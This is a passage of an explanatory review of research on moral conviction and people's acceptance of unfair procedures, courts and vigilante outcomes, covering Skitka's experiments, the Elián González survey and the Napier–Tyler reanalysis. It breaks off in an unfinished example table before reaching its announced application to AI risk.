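# Moral conviction and the acceptance of illegitimate means, with the case of AI risk

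## What counts as a moral conviction, and as an illegitimate means

A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder sees as based on a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. Psychologists have studied since 2001 how such attitudes change people's view of authority. They have often found that people with a moral conviction about an issue judge courts, rules and tactics largely by whether these deliver the outcome they think right. Most of the studies concern political disputes such as abortion, the death penalty and same-sex marriage. More recently, researchers have found that people hold moral convictions about artificial intelligence as well. This raises the question of whether people who see the danger from AI as a moral matter become readier to accept means that they would otherwise reject.

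### One opinion, held in three ways

Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, explain moral conviction using the example of marijuana legalization. One person supports legalization because she enjoys the drug, and she would probably not end a friendship over it. Another supports it because it has become normal, now that many American states have legalized marijuana. A third sees it as a question of right and wrong, and the answer is as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. A poll that only asked whether they support legalization would not distinguish between them.

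*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) sets out in full the domain theory of attitudes, which accounts for that difference. A preference is a matter of taste, and people easily tolerate the tastes of others. A convention rests on a group's norms or an authority's word, and applies only within that group. Americans, for example, think it wrong to drive on the left at home but acceptable in Britain. People expect their moral convictions to apply everywhere, and think them true in roughly the way that facts are true. The theory also predicts that moral convictions come with stronger emotion, feel like obligations, resist change and make people less tolerant of those who disagree.

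The most important prediction for the question of means is about authority. A rule or ruling more or less settles a matter of convention, but when people hold a moral conviction, they tend to think that their duties follow from the purposes that rules and authorities are supposed to serve, not from the rules and authorities themselves. Skitka and colleagues add that this does not make moral conviction hostile to authority as such. A court that rules the right way, in their view, keeps its standing and may even gain some, while one that rules the wrong way risks losing it.

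### Measuring conviction by asking

Researchers often decide for themselves which issues are moral. Skitka and colleagues cite a study of the 2004 American presidential election that treated abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war as a nonmoral one, without asking voters whether they saw the war in moral terms, as many presumably did. Stanley Milgram likewise interpreted his obedience experiments as a contest between morality and strong situational pressure, although he had not asked his participants whether they saw the situation as a moral one.

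The issues people treat as moral also change over time, which is a reason not to use a fixed list. People once saw smoking as a matter of taste, but over fifty or sixty years they have steadily come to see it more as a moral issue. The first American restrictions on abortion arose from concerns about medical licensing and from doctors' wish to limit competition from midwives and homeopaths. Even today, some people support legal abortion only because they want the option in case of an unwanted pregnancy, and others oppose it because their church does. Neither attitude is necessarily a moral conviction in the sense used here.

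Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people about it. In the usual questions, which Skitka and colleagues list, respondents rate how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", how far they rest on basic questions of right and wrong, and how far on moral principles. Each answer is on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). An older version, which Hornsey and colleagues used in 2003, has a nine-point scale, and one of its questions is whether the person's position is "a moral stance". The score is separate from the position. A committed opponent and a committed supporter of the death penalty can both answer 5, and two people on the same side can answer 1 and 5. Measuring conviction by degree is useful because its strength predicts how far people keep away from opponents better than a yes-or-no answer about whether the issue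 is moral.

Moral foundations theory is the best-known approach of the other kind. It begins with a list of moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) and measures how much weight people give to each. *Values in Context* (Teas, Hanson and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in five studies with 3,327 participants and four issues. It concluded, drawing also on earlier research, that the foundations may predict which side a person takes better than they predict whether the person feels the position to be moral. For many people, some foundations, such as authority, may be conventional values rather than moral ones. A researcher who used a foundations questionnaire to find people with moral convictions might well pick the wrong people.

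Asking people also has a weakness, because it relies on them to know and report what their attitudes rest on. There is some reason to trust their answers, since children as young as 39 months can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But people can easily see what the questions measure, and they may claim to act on principle because it sounds better than self-interest. In one of their studies, Novak and Skitka found that the wish to look good could not explain the link between moral conviction and people's sense of personal identity. It could still affect the results of other studies that use the scale.

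### Conviction and attitude strength

An attitude can be very strong without being a moral conviction. Psychologists use the term "attitude strength" for how important, certain, extreme or central an attitude is to the person who has it. Moral attitudes usually score high on all of these. But a homeowner may also fight a planned motorway with total certainty, and think about little else for a year, only because it would lower the price of her house.

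In a 2005 paper, Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and E. G. Sargis examined whether moral conviction is another contributor to attitude strength "or something more". Bauman and Helzer (2023) describe the paper's best-known experiment in *Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others*. In class at the start of the semester, students completed measures of how strong their attitude to abortion was and how closely it was tied to their moral beliefs. Later, each came to a laboratory to meet another student, whom the experimenter described as strongly pro-choice. The other student was absent, but a jacket and a book bag lay on one chair. The experimenter asked the participant to take a second chair from a stack and sit down while he went to look for the student, then returned and measured the distance between the chairs. With attitude strength held constant, pro-life students with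 stronger moral conviction sat farther away, and pro-choice students with stronger moral conviction sat closer.

In the paper's surveys, too, respondents with stronger moral conviction about issues such as capital punishment or nuclear power felt less comfortable with people who disagreed. They wanted to avoid them as friends and romantic partners, and even as shopkeepers and doctors. This again held after the researchers controlled for several measures of attitude strength, which amounts to comparing people whose attitudes are equally strong. In some analyses, the strength measures were even related to these responses in the opposite direction from conviction, which is hard to explain if they all measure the same thing.

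Novak and Skitka describe a later experiment that tested whether moral conviction helps people resist group pressure. Students first reported their view on torturing suspected terrorists and how much that view was a moral conviction. At least a day later, they came to a laboratory and joined a computer discussion in which everyone else appeared to disagree with them, and they always had to answer last. Students with stronger moral conviction conformed less, and other measures of attitude strength did not explain the difference.

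Moral conviction also seems to involve more than strong feeling. Cole Wright, Cullum and Schwab (2008) separated the belief that an issue is moral from the emotion that goes with it, and found that the belief was sufficient for many kinds of intolerance. Many people's moral views come from their faith, but when Skitka, Hanson, Washburn and colleagues (2018) pooled a set of studies, the evidence best fitted the view that moral and religious convictions are distinct.

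None of these studies randomly assigned moral convictions. They measured the convictions people already had and adjusted for other differences, so an unmeasured difference could still explain the results. Sitting far from an opponent is also different from cheating one. The 2005 paper does support the narrower claim that asking about importance or certainty is no substitute for asking about morality. For their 2021 review, Skitka and colleagues excluded any study that used such a substitute.

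Researchers call an attitude that is both strong and moral a moral mandate. Mullen and Nadler (2008) give the example of a person whose attitude to abortion is extreme, important and certain, and who also ties it to core moral values. People with a mandate insist on a particular outcome, and the moral mandate effect is the finding that they judge a decision's fairness by that outcome, with little regard to the procedure behind it. This differs from moral disengagement, in which people suspend their moral standards so that they can do harm without guilt, because people with a mandate keep their standards and use them to justify what they do. It also differs from moral licensing, in which people excuse a lapse by pointing to their earlier good deeds rather than to the outcome they seek.

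### Objective and universal

If a moral conviction feels like knowledge of a fact, such as the sum of 2 and 2, that could help explain why a vote or a court ruling would fail to shift it. G. Scott Morgan and Skitka tested whether people see their moral convictions this way in a 2020 conference paper, which Skitka and colleagues summarize. Participants reported how strong their moral conviction was on issues such as gun control and immigration, and how far they thought their own position was objectively true and valid for everyone. Across 21 issues in three studies, conviction correlated with perceived objectivity at r = 0.50 and with perceived universality at r = 0.44, with roughly 4,700 observations for each correlation. Conviction therefore shared about a quarter of its variation with perceived objectivity and about a fifth with perceived universality.

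Those correlations are large by the standards of survey research, but many people evidently have a strong moral conviction without thinking it an objective truth. Moss and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which ordinary people did not consistently treat moral questions as having objectively true answers. Their responses varied widely from one moral issue to another, and also varied with social influences. The correlations are compatible with this work because they concern differences in how moral an issue feels, while the earlier work concerns issues that already count as moral. But both results are reasons not to include objectivity in the definition of moral conviction. The abstract of the 2008 paper by Cole Wright and colleagues comes close to doing so, since it glosses "moral" as "objectively grounded, non-negotiable". A study that used this definition could not test whether people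 with moral convictions refuse to negotiate, because the definition already assumes that they do.

### A ladder of illegitimate means

Illegitimate means are ways of pursuing an outcome that break the surrounding society's accepted rules. The person who breaks these rules may think the breach entirely justified, and those are the cases of interest here. The means vary greatly in seriousness, so it helps to rank them.

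| Means | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair procedure | The expectation of a hearing and an impartial decision | A committee gives money to the right cause without letting its members speak |
| Defiance of law | The duty to accept a valid ruling | Citizens treat a Supreme Court judgment as not binding on them |
| Deceit | The rule against lying | A campaigner invents figures to win a vote |
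| Property damage | The rights of owners | Activists sabotage machinery |
| Violence | The safety of persons | A vigilante kills a defendant before the trial |

The order is for convenience and is not a measured scale. Tolerating an unfair committee does not in itself bring someone closer to sabotage, and evidence about the mildest means is not evidence about the most severe. Protest researchers use the term "nonnormative action" for protest that breaks the rules of the surrounding society, such as sabotage or assault, so the term mostly covers the more severe means.

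Most of what people do out of moral conviction is legitimate, such as voting, volunteering, writing to officials and marching. Skitka and colleagues report a pooled analysis of 39,085 cases and 40 issues, which found that stronger moral conviction went with more political engagement of this kind, equally on the left and on the right. Refusing to defer to authority can also be admirable. Novak and Skitka observe that the same trait that weakens respect for the rule of law can protect people from obeying a malevolent authority.

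A second distinction is between approving of an act, intending it and doing it. A respondent who says in a survey that a vigilante killing was fair has approved of something that somebody else did in a story, with no consequences for herself. Saying that one would join an illegal blockade goes further, but people often do not act on such statements. Conduct is the hardest of the three to study, and the conduct that researchers can observe in a laboratory is usually minor. In one experiment by Mullen and Nadler, the offence was stealing a pen.

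There is evidence of a gap between what people intend and what they do. In 2007, Hornsey, Smith and Begg studied whether people with moral convictions would move further away from a group norm that went against them, which psychologists call counter-conformity. According to the paper's title, the effect "emerges on intentions but not behaviors". Skitka and colleagues cite the same paper for a more modest result, that such people at least do not give in to the group when they act in public. Findings about approval are therefore weak evidence of how many people would act, especially on the higher rungs.

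### The view before 2001

Before 2001, the central finding of research on fairness was the fair process effect, in which people who think a procedure is fair are more willing to accept a bad outcome as fair too. Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is reached, for example whether those affected had a chance to speak, which the literature calls voice. People who were treated with dignity and respect thought the procedure fairer and accepted the decision more readily, even when they would have preferred a different one.

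The standard explanation, as Novak and Skitka describe it, was that people cared more about their standing with authorities and peers than about the material result. A judge who listens patiently to the losing side shows that the loser is a respected member of the community, which softens the loss. This idea was attractive for courts and governments because they can give everyone a hearing even though they can't give everyone the outcome they want.

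The early work did not consider whether people had a moral stake in the outcome. People who are unsure of the right answer may reasonably look to the procedure for guidance, but those who know the answer, or feel they know it, can use it to judge both the decision and the court. If a hearing wins acceptance by showing people where they stand, it should be much less effective with people who care more about the outcome than about their standing. Experimenters began testing this prediction in 2001.

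## 2001–2002: Experiments in which fair procedure stopped mattering

People rioted after a jury acquitted the police officers charged with beating Rodney King, a Black man in Los Angeles. The jury did not represent the community, and many people thought the verdict plainly wrong. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, asked whether people had rioted because of the jury, the verdict or both. The case could not settle this because it combined a doubtful procedure with an unwelcome verdict, so Skitka and Houston wrote fictional murder trials in which they could vary the two separately.

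They first checked whether people want particular verdicts at all. Sixty-one undergraduates rated seven statements on a scale from 1 (very much disagree) to 9 (very much agree). Five were versions of the view that a just trial convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, and average agreement with each was above 7. Another was closer to the lawyer's view, that it is tolerable for some guilty people to go free when nobody can prove their guilt, and its average was 5.08, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The students rejected the last statement, that they never think about whether verdicts are fair (2.49).

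Skitka and Houston took this as evidence that ordinary people have moral mandates about trials. The evidence is rather thin, because almost anyone would agree that courts should get the right answer, including people who care a great deal about how courts reach it.

### A murder trial in twelve versions

In the next experiment, 136 undergraduates each read a newspaper report about a man named Smith, whom the police suspected of murdering a young married couple during a burglary. Smith was a cousin of one of the victims and had recently left prison on parole. A detective acted on an informer's tip, obtained a search warrant and found items in Smith's apartment that might be connected to the crime. The case then went to a jury. Skitka and Houston used twelve versions of the report, combining three variations of the evidence of guilt with two procedures and two verdicts.

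Readers learned things about Smith's guilt that the police did not know. In some versions he had boasted to friends about the murders, so he was obviously guilty. In others a friend of his had boasted about them, so Smith was obviously innocent. In the rest, people who knew the investigation well disagreed deeply about whether he was guilty.

Whether the procedure was proper depended on how the detective got his warrant. In the proper version, he admitted to the magistrate that he had never dealt with the informer and did not know how reliable the man was. The magistrate granted the warrant anyway, but the trial judge later ruled that this was a mistake and excluded the evidence. In the improper version, the detective falsely told the magistrate that the informer had a long record of reliability. The judge did not know about the lie and let the jury hear the evidence over the defence's objections.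 The jury then either convicted Smith or acquitted him.

The students rated how far they agreed that the outcome of the trial was fair, from −4 (strongly disagree) to +4 (strongly agree). When they knew whether Smith was guilty, they thought the outcome fairer if the verdict was correct. This held whether Smith was guilty or innocent, and whether or not the detective had lied. The verdict's correctness accounted for 41% of the variation in their ratings, and the procedure for 3%.

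The small figure for procedure hides a difference between the defendants. When Smith's guilt was unclear, the average rating of the outcome was 1.04 if the detective had been honest and −0.41 if he had lied, a gap of 1.45 points. When Smith was clearly guilty or clearly innocent, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the detective's honesty) depends on another (what readers know about guilt). Honesty seems to matter a good deal to readers who are unsure of Smith's guilt and hardly at all to those who know the answer, so a single average across all the defendants would wrongly suggest that it matters a little to everyone.

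Even the gap for unclear guilt is somewhat uncertain. The comparison had only about 23 students on each side, and the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If the procedure made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about six times in a hundred. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on the students who knew the truth about Smith.

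All the participants also rated the fairness of the investigation and trial separately from the outcome. Their ratings averaged 0.29 when the detective was honest and −1.29 when he lied, and this difference did not depend significantly on what they knew about Smith's guilt. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Due process had little effect on whether students with inside knowledge thought the outcome fair, but they still thought the dishonest procedure less fair than the honest one.

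Students also rated the procedure as less fair when it ended in a verdict they knew to be wrong. The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the averages printed in the paper are inconsistent. The overall average for the guilty defendant is 1.08, which is higher than both of the averages it should combine (1.06 after a conviction and −0.09 after an acquittal).

Skitka and Houston had expected people to find fault with procedures in this way. They argued that people search a procedure for flaws to explain how it failed when they think the outcome is wrong, but have little reason to look closely when they think it is right. The students rated the procedure only once, after they knew the verdict, so the experiment can't show that anyone revised an earlier opinion.

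*When Outcomes Prompt Criticism of Procedures* (Mullen and Skitka, 2006) found that newspaper editorials about the King trial mentioned its procedures only after the acquittal, although there had been possible grounds for concern before it. The editorials also mentioned racism more often afterwards. This is what one would expect if people judge a procedure by its result, but it is only suggestive, because editorial writers naturally have more to say about a trial after a shocking verdict.

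### An execution and a shooting

The procedure may have mattered so little in this experiment only because the breach, a lie about an informer, was mild compared with convicting an innocent man. Skitka and Houston therefore ran another experiment with a much more serious breach. They had 123 undergraduates read about the same murders and the honest investigation, in a report they described as real. In half the versions, Smith had a proper trial, the jury convicted him, and the state executed him. In the other half, the murdered husband's father shot Smith dead as officers led him into the courthouse, then collapsed and sobbed about avenging his son and daughter-in-law. Smith died in every version, so the students' ratings could not depend on whether he escaped punishment.

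When Smith's guilt was unclear, the students rated the fairness of his fate at an average of 0.35 after a trial and −1.29 after the shooting. When they knew that he was guilty, or that he was innocent, their ratings after the trial and the shooting did not differ significantly. The interaction between guilt and procedure was significant this time, so this experiment is the stronger evidence of the two.

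The evidence that people accept an illegitimate killing comes entirely from the case in which Smith was known to be guilty. Few people would expect a fair trial to make it fair to execute an innocent man, so it is not surprising that students thought the innocent Smith's death about equally unfair either way. For the guilty Smith, it is less clear that there was no difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the paper's test statistics imply a gap of around 1 point when he was guilty, compared with 1.64 when his guilt was unclear and about 0.2 when he was innocent. With some twenty students in each group, a gap of 1 point could easily be chance, but it could also be real.

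It is also not entirely clear what the students approved of. Their rating of the outcome's fairness was the average of three answers, including their responses to the statements that "Smith deserved what happened to him" and that he got the outcome he deserved. A student could think that a double murderer deserved to die and still think that the father had no right to shoot him. The students were not asked whether the father had acted rightly. He was also a very sympathetic vigilante, and they might have been less understanding if a stranger had shot Smith.

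The students did rate the trial (0.30) as a fairer procedure than the shooting (−0.23). Skitka and Houston had predicted that students who knew whether Smith was guilty would rate the two procedures as equally fair or equally unfair, but the preference for the trial did not depend significantly on his guilt. Still, half a point is a remarkably small difference between a jury trial and a killing outside a courthouse. Knowing whether Smith was guilty made a larger difference to the students, who on average rated the procedure at 1.44 when he was guilty and at −0.59 when he was innocent.

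Skitka and Houston concluded that moral mandates appear to "legitimize any procedure so long as the mandated end is achieved", and suggested that people could use them to justify riots and vigilantism. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people who know a man is guilty judge his fate mostly by whether he deserved it. They did not test support for political violence, which separate studies examined more than a decade later.

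### Knowing that a defendant is guilty

The main weakness of both experiments is that neither measured moral conviction. The students had never heard of Smith before the experiment. The report made it obvious that he was guilty, or innocent, and Skitka and Houston assumed that this gave the students a moral mandate about the verdict. In the vigilante experiment they asked whether "true justice" required that Smith be punished, and students agreed far more when he was guilty (3.19) than when he was innocent (−0.50). This confirms that the outcome students wanted depended on his guilt, but it doesn't show how far they saw that outcome as a matter of right and wrong, or whether those who did cared less about procedure.

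The results can also be explained without morality. A trial is partly a way of finding out who committed a crime, and a reader who already knows has less need of it. Skitka and Houston cite earlier experiments that fit this explanation. In a 1998 study by Van den Bos and colleagues, for example, people used the fairness of a procedure to judge their own outcome when they did not know what others had received, and relied on it less when they did. This knowledge is not a moral conviction, yet it made procedure matter less, much as knowing the truth about Smith did.

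The 2001 experiments would also probably not have qualified for the 2021 review by Skitka and colleagues, which excluded studies that did not ask participants whether they saw the issue as moral.

Skitka and Houston acknowledged part of the problem. They wrote that further research had to show whether moral mandates explain anything that strong attitudes do not, and they described early results from the disputed American presidential election of 2000. Skitka and Bauman had asked people how far their choice of candidate was tied to their core moral values and convictions. The answers predicted who reported voting and how people reacted to proposals for settling the dispute, such as counting ballots by hand or leaving it to the courts. Both results held after the researchers controlled for party loyalty and for how strongly people felt about who should win.

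### The value protection model

In her next study, *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends* (2002), Skitka measured the moral mandates people already held on abortion, civil rights and immigration, and used them to test what she called the value protection model.

The model assumes that people want to see themselves as genuinely good, and that they do so partly by taking a stand on some of the issues their values apply to. Skitka and Houston give the example of someone who values the sanctity of life and expresses this by opposing abortion. She may then feel little pressure to oppose the death penalty, although the same value would seem to require it. A court ruling in favour of abortion would threaten her sense of who she is, while a ruling in favour of the death penalty might leave her unmoved. According to the model, she protects herself from the threat by rejecting the abortion ruling and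 finding fault with the court.

Earlier research on justice had mostly assumed one of two motives, which *Morality and justice* (2008) describes as maximizing one's own benefit and maximizing one's status and social value. Concern for morality was a third motive, which could conflict with both.

The value protection model differs from the procedural-fairness view mainly in what it predicts when a trusted institution makes a decision that people think immoral. Suppose two people oppose abortion, one with a moral mandate and one without, and both have always thought the Supreme Court's procedures fair. The court then rules in favour of abortion rights. If fair procedure persuades people to accept decisions they dislike, their earlier good opinion of the court should make the ruling easier for both to accept. The value protection model predicts that this opinion will do little to persuade the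 person with the mandate, who will think the ruling unfair and probably decide that the procedure was unfair too.

The model also predicts that as long as the court leaves abortion alone, and so poses no threat, people with a mandate will think its procedures just as fair as other people do. Without this prediction, the model would be hard to tell apart from the simpler idea that people with strong moral views generally distrust courts.

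Skitka's results fitted both predictions. When the institutions posed no obvious threat to people's positions, having a mandate was unrelated to how fair people thought the institutions' procedures were. When the Supreme Court or a state referendum did pose a possible threat, the strength of people's mandates predicted how fair they thought the procedure and outcome were, whether they accepted the decision, and how morally outraged they were. Their earlier ratings of the procedure did not predict these reactions.

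The referendum is the more striking case, because it gives every voter a say.

*Moral Spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) notes that the decisions in this study were hypothetical, so participants were not affected by the outcome. A person might denounce an imaginary ruling and yet accept a real one. *Of Different Minds* (Skitka, 2003) extended the theory into a broader model of when people become concerned about justice and how they then decide what is fair. But the value protection model still needed to be tested on a real government decision.

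### The Elián González case

The custody dispute over Elián González provided one. He was five years old when rescuers found him floating in an inner tube off the coast of Florida. The boat bringing him from Cuba had capsized, drowning his mother and most of the other passengers. His father wanted him back in Cuba, while his relatives in Miami wanted to keep him. After months of negotiation, federal agents took him from the relatives' house by force in a raid before dawn on the day before Easter 2000. Several weeks later he returned to Cuba with his father.

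The Christian Century cited a *Miami Herald* poll from early April in which 92% of African Americans in Miami and 76% of white, non-Hispanic residents wanted the boy to go back to his father, compared with 9% of Cubans. Press photographs made the raid famous. Reason's *Reading Elian* (2000) describes front-page pictures around the world in which an armed agent reaches for the boy as he recoils in horror.

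Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen had surveyed a national random sample several weeks before the raid, asking how fairly the government and other authorities were handling the case and measuring how far each person had a moral mandate about how it should end. They then measured reactions immediately after the raid, and again on the day Elián returned to Cuba. The timing is the study's main strength, because mandates measured before the raid could not have been a reaction to it. If they had measured mandates only afterward, anger about the raid might have led people to report stronger moral views.

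Skitka and Mullen published the study in 2002. According to Skitka and Houston's summary, the strength of people's mandates best predicted how fair they thought the procedure and the outcome were, and whether they accepted the decision. This was true both after the raid and after the boy's return. Adding people's original opinions about the fairness of the procedure to the statistical model did not significantly improve the predictions. It should have if the procedural-fairness view were right, because people who had thought the authorities were fair in the first survey should have been more willing to accept what the authorities did later.

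That last result calls for caution, because the first survey asked about the negotiations and the government then sent armed agents into a family's house. Someone who had thought the negotiations fair could reasonably object to the raid, with or without a moral mandate, and that alone would weaken the link between the earlier and later ratings of procedure. It would not explain why the mandates predicted the later ratings so well, but people's loyalties might. Being part of the Cuban exile community, for example, could lead a person both to have a mandate about the case and to resent the raid.

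Napier and Tyler (2008) also questioned the analysis in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?*, which re-examined both 2002 papers. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their conclusions in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* but conceded that earlier views of procedure sometimes predict later ones.

The two 2002 studies partly answer the objection to the murder-trial experiments. They measured mandates that people already had, and in neither study did people know a fact that the authorities had missed, as the readers of the Smith reports did. Whether Elián belonged with his father, for example, was not a fact that a boast to a friend could reveal. The studies were less successful at separating morality from strength of feeling, because a moral mandate is by definition a strong attitude as well as a moral one. Separating the two required a distinct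 measure of moral conviction, as in the 2005 paper by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis. Skitka later asked a national sample about a real Supreme Court ruling that allowed Oregon to decide for itself on physician-assisted suicide. Skitka and colleagues report that reactions again depended on the strength of people's moral conviction about the issue, and not on what they had thought of the court beforehand.

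Researchers who measured real convictions about abortion or a child's future could not assign them at random, as Skitka and Houston had done with students' belief that Smith was guilty. The reason for the effect was also still uncertain. Skitka and Houston had not tested whether a threat to identity explained their results, and anger alone at a wrong outcome could produce the same answers.

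## 2006–2009: Anger as the cause, and the dispute over fair procedure

The early experiments suggested that people with a moral stake in an outcome judge fairness largely by that outcome, but did not show why. For example, a pro-choice reader who learns that a jury has convicted a doctor of performing an unlawful late-term abortion thinks the verdict unfair, and also thinks less of the trial than she would have after an acquittal. *Exploring the Psychological Underpinnings of the Moral Mandate Effect* (Mullen and Skitka, 2006) compared three explanations for such reactions.

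One explanation is motivated reasoning, which Skitka and Houston had already suggested in 2001. A reader who thinks a conviction is wrong goes back over the trial and finds a doubtful ruling that she would have ignored after an acquittal. If this is right, people should find more flaws after a verdict they think is wrong, and those flaws should account for their low ratings.

Another explanation, which Mullen and Skitka called group differentiation, is that the reader sees the doctor as on her side and the prosecution as opponents, and people tend to think it fair when their own side does well. If so, her ratings should depend on how closely she identifies with the doctor, and she need not consider the procedure.

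The anger hypothesis is that her moral conviction makes her angry, and the anger makes her judge everything connected with the trial more harshly. She would then rate both the verdict and the procedure lower, even if she could not point to anything wrong with the procedure.

All three explanations predict the same low ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which is right. The explanations differ over how the verdict leads to the rating, which researchers can examine with mediation analysis. Suppose that a verdict against people's convictions lowers their fairness ratings by 2 points and raises their anger by 1 point. Suppose also that, among people who heard the same verdict, each extra point of anger goes with a rating 1.5 points lower. Researchers would multiply the last two figures (1 × 1.5) and attribute 1.5 points of the 2-point drop to anger. They can do the same calculation for finding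 flaws and for identifying with the doctor, and see which of the three accounts for most of the drop.

Mullen and Skitka ran two studies of how people reacted to hypothetical legal decisions, and the results supported the anger hypothesis.

### How far the anger result goes

The calculation is only as reliable as its second step. An experimenter can randomly assign who reads about a guilty verdict, so the rise in anger is a real effect of the verdict. But how angry each reader gets at the same verdict is not randomly assigned, and the angriest readers may differ in other ways that also lower their ratings, such as having had a bad experience with the courts.

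People could instead get angry because they think the verdict is unfair. Fairness theory, as described in the 2016 edition of *Morality and justice*, has roughly this order. According to the theory, people consider whether things would have turned out better if someone had acted differently, whether that person could have done so, and whether he should have. If they judge that he should have, they become angry and want retribution. A mediation analysis cannot show whether anger or perceived unfairness came first, because swapping the two leaves the correlations between them unchanged.

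Anger and judgments of unfairness are also hard to measure separately. Napier and Tyler reported that they could not distinguish people's ratings of outcome fairness from their ratings of moral outrage in the data from Skitka's 2002 study of abortion, civil rights and immigration. If people partly mean "outrageous" when they say "unfair", anger will seem to explain unfairness very well. Anger may also have had an advantage over the other two explanations because people can report it more accurately than how hard they looked for flaws.

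Anger is not unique to moral convictions, either. *The role of anger in mediating the effects of procedural justice* describes an experiment in which unfair treatment by an authority made people angry, and this anger led to some of the treatment's other effects. An angry response to a trial could therefore be a response to the procedure. What people call anger may also include other emotions. *The Interactive Effect of Anger and Disgust in Moral Outrage and Judgments* used photographs of a murder victim and found that anger increased people's confidence in a guilty verdict, through moral outrage, only when they also felt at least moderate disgust. Disgust increased their confidence through moral outrage however angry they were.

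The story of the doctor comes from an experiment by Mullen and Nadler, who measured anger along with judgments of fairness. A week beforehand, students reported their position on abortion and answered four questions about how much of a moral conviction it was. Mullen and Nadler classified students as having a pro-choice mandate if they supported legal abortion at least moderately and scored at or near the top of the conviction scale. They excluded the 20 students with a pro-life mandate, who were too few to study, and two students who misremembered the verdict, which left 115. The table gives the average responses.

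| | Pro-choice mandate, doctor acquitted | Pro-choice mandate, doctor convicted | No mandate, doctor acquitted | No mandate, doctor convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the verdict (−3 to +3) | 1.54 | −0.33 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| Willingness to accept it (−3 to +3) | 2.07 | −0.58 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Anger (1 to 5) | 1.36 | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.07 |

On all three measures, the verdict made more difference to students with a mandate, as the theory predicts. But these students were not very angry about the conviction, averaging 2.33, which is well below the middle of the scale and only about a quarter of a point above the other students' average. They rated the conviction only slightly less fair than the others did (by 0.19 points), but the acquittal a good deal fairer (by 0.85). Much of the effect on fairness seems to have come from approval of the verdict they considered right, which anger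 at a wrong verdict does not readily explain.

The comparison also mixes moral conviction with support for legal abortion. The students without a mandate included people who supported legal abortion without moral conviction, but also people who supported it only weakly or not at all. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from how strongly they favoured legal abortion rather than from how far they saw it as a moral issue.

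Anger is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause. Researchers could test this better by changing people's anger directly, for example by giving some of them time to calm down before they judged the trial, and measuring whether the effect of the verdict shrank.

### Napier and Tyler's reanalysis

Skitka had concluded from her 2002 study that for people with a moral mandate "any means justifies the mandated end". Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler thought this far too strong. Tyler was one of the main proponents of the theory that people accept unwelcome decisions when authorities treat them fairly. He and Napier reanalysed both 2002 studies and concluded that fair procedure consistently influenced how people reacted to authorities, even when a decision threatened their mandates.

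In the data on abortion, civil rights and immigration, Napier and Tyler found that people who had thought an institution's procedures fair before the threatening decision were more likely to think them fair afterwards. They did not find that these earlier opinions influenced how fair people thought the outcome was. Skitka had found the same, and took the lack of influence on outcome judgments as evidence that procedure did not matter to people with moral mandates. Napier and Tyler instead attributed it to the way outcome fairness was measured.

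Napier and Tyler distrusted the measure of moral mandates for reasons besides its overlap with outrage. People's mandates on abortion and immigration together accounted for 30% of the variation in how fair they thought a court decision was on a different issue, gay rights. Napier and Tyler suspected that the questions about mandates and the questions about fairness were partly measuring the same thing. They may be right, but people who take the liberal side on abortion and immigration often take it on gay rights too, so one would expect a fairly strong link anyway.

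The other reason seems more serious. People's earlier opinions of the procedure were almost unrelated to how fair they judged the outcome, even among those without a mandate, who should have shown the ordinary fair process effect. Either the measure was faulty, and its failure to detect an effect of procedure is weak evidence that there was none, or procedure made no difference to anyone, and moral mandates can't be the reason.

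However, Napier and Tyler did not have this survey's original answers. They simulated a data set from the correlations Skitka had published, which describe the sample as a whole and do not show whether procedure mattered more to people without mandates than to people with them. If the simulated data matched only those correlations, the two groups would look much alike whatever the real respondents had thought. The finding about people without mandates may therefore be a product of the method.

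Napier and Tyler's results for the Elián González survey were a more direct challenge. In the original study, 37.5% of respondents had a mandate that the boy should return to Cuba, 17.3% that he should stay in the United States, and 45.3% had a weaker mandate or none. Napier and Tyler found that opinions of the procedure before the raid influenced all the reactions they examined after the case was resolved, including how fair people thought the outcome was. They did not find that this influence was weaker among people with mandates. The results were the same when they divided people into groups using the original study's proportions.

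This result contradicts the 2002 report, in which people's earlier opinions of the procedure did not significantly improve the predictions. It does not quite show that procedure mattered equally to everyone, because surveys often fail to detect this kind of difference between groups, as McClelland and Judd described in a 1993 paper. If Napier and Tyler worked from simulated data here too, they could hardly have detected one.

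Skitka and Mullen (2008) stood by their original analysis in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*. They maintained that when people have strong moral convictions, their opinion of a procedure before a decision has little or no effect on whether they think the outcome is fair or accept the decision. They pointed out that Napier and Tyler had also found no effect on outcome fairness in the first data set. But they accepted that earlier opinions of a procedure sometimes predict later opinions of it, even among people with a moral stake in the outcome.

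Napier and Tyler were right on that last point, which is enough to rule out the claim that people with moral mandates don't care about procedure. The murder-trial experiments of 2001 had already suggested the same, since students thought the dishonest procedure was less fair regardless of what they knew about the defendant's guilt.

### Why it matters when researchers ask

The two sides also disagreed about how to study whether people accept a decision. Napier and Tyler's statistical model predicted acceptance from ratings of the outcome and the procedure that people gave after the decision. Skitka and Mullen left these ratings out of their model because a cause has to come before its effect.

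In an invented example, four people oppose abortion as a matter of moral conviction. Ann and Ben live in a state whose court upholds restrictions on abortion, while Cara and Dan live in a state whose court strikes such restrictions down. All four rate their court's procedures from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) before and after the ruling. After the ruling, they also rate the outcome.

| Person | Ruling | Procedure, rated before | Procedure, rated after | Outcome |
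|---|---|---|---|---|
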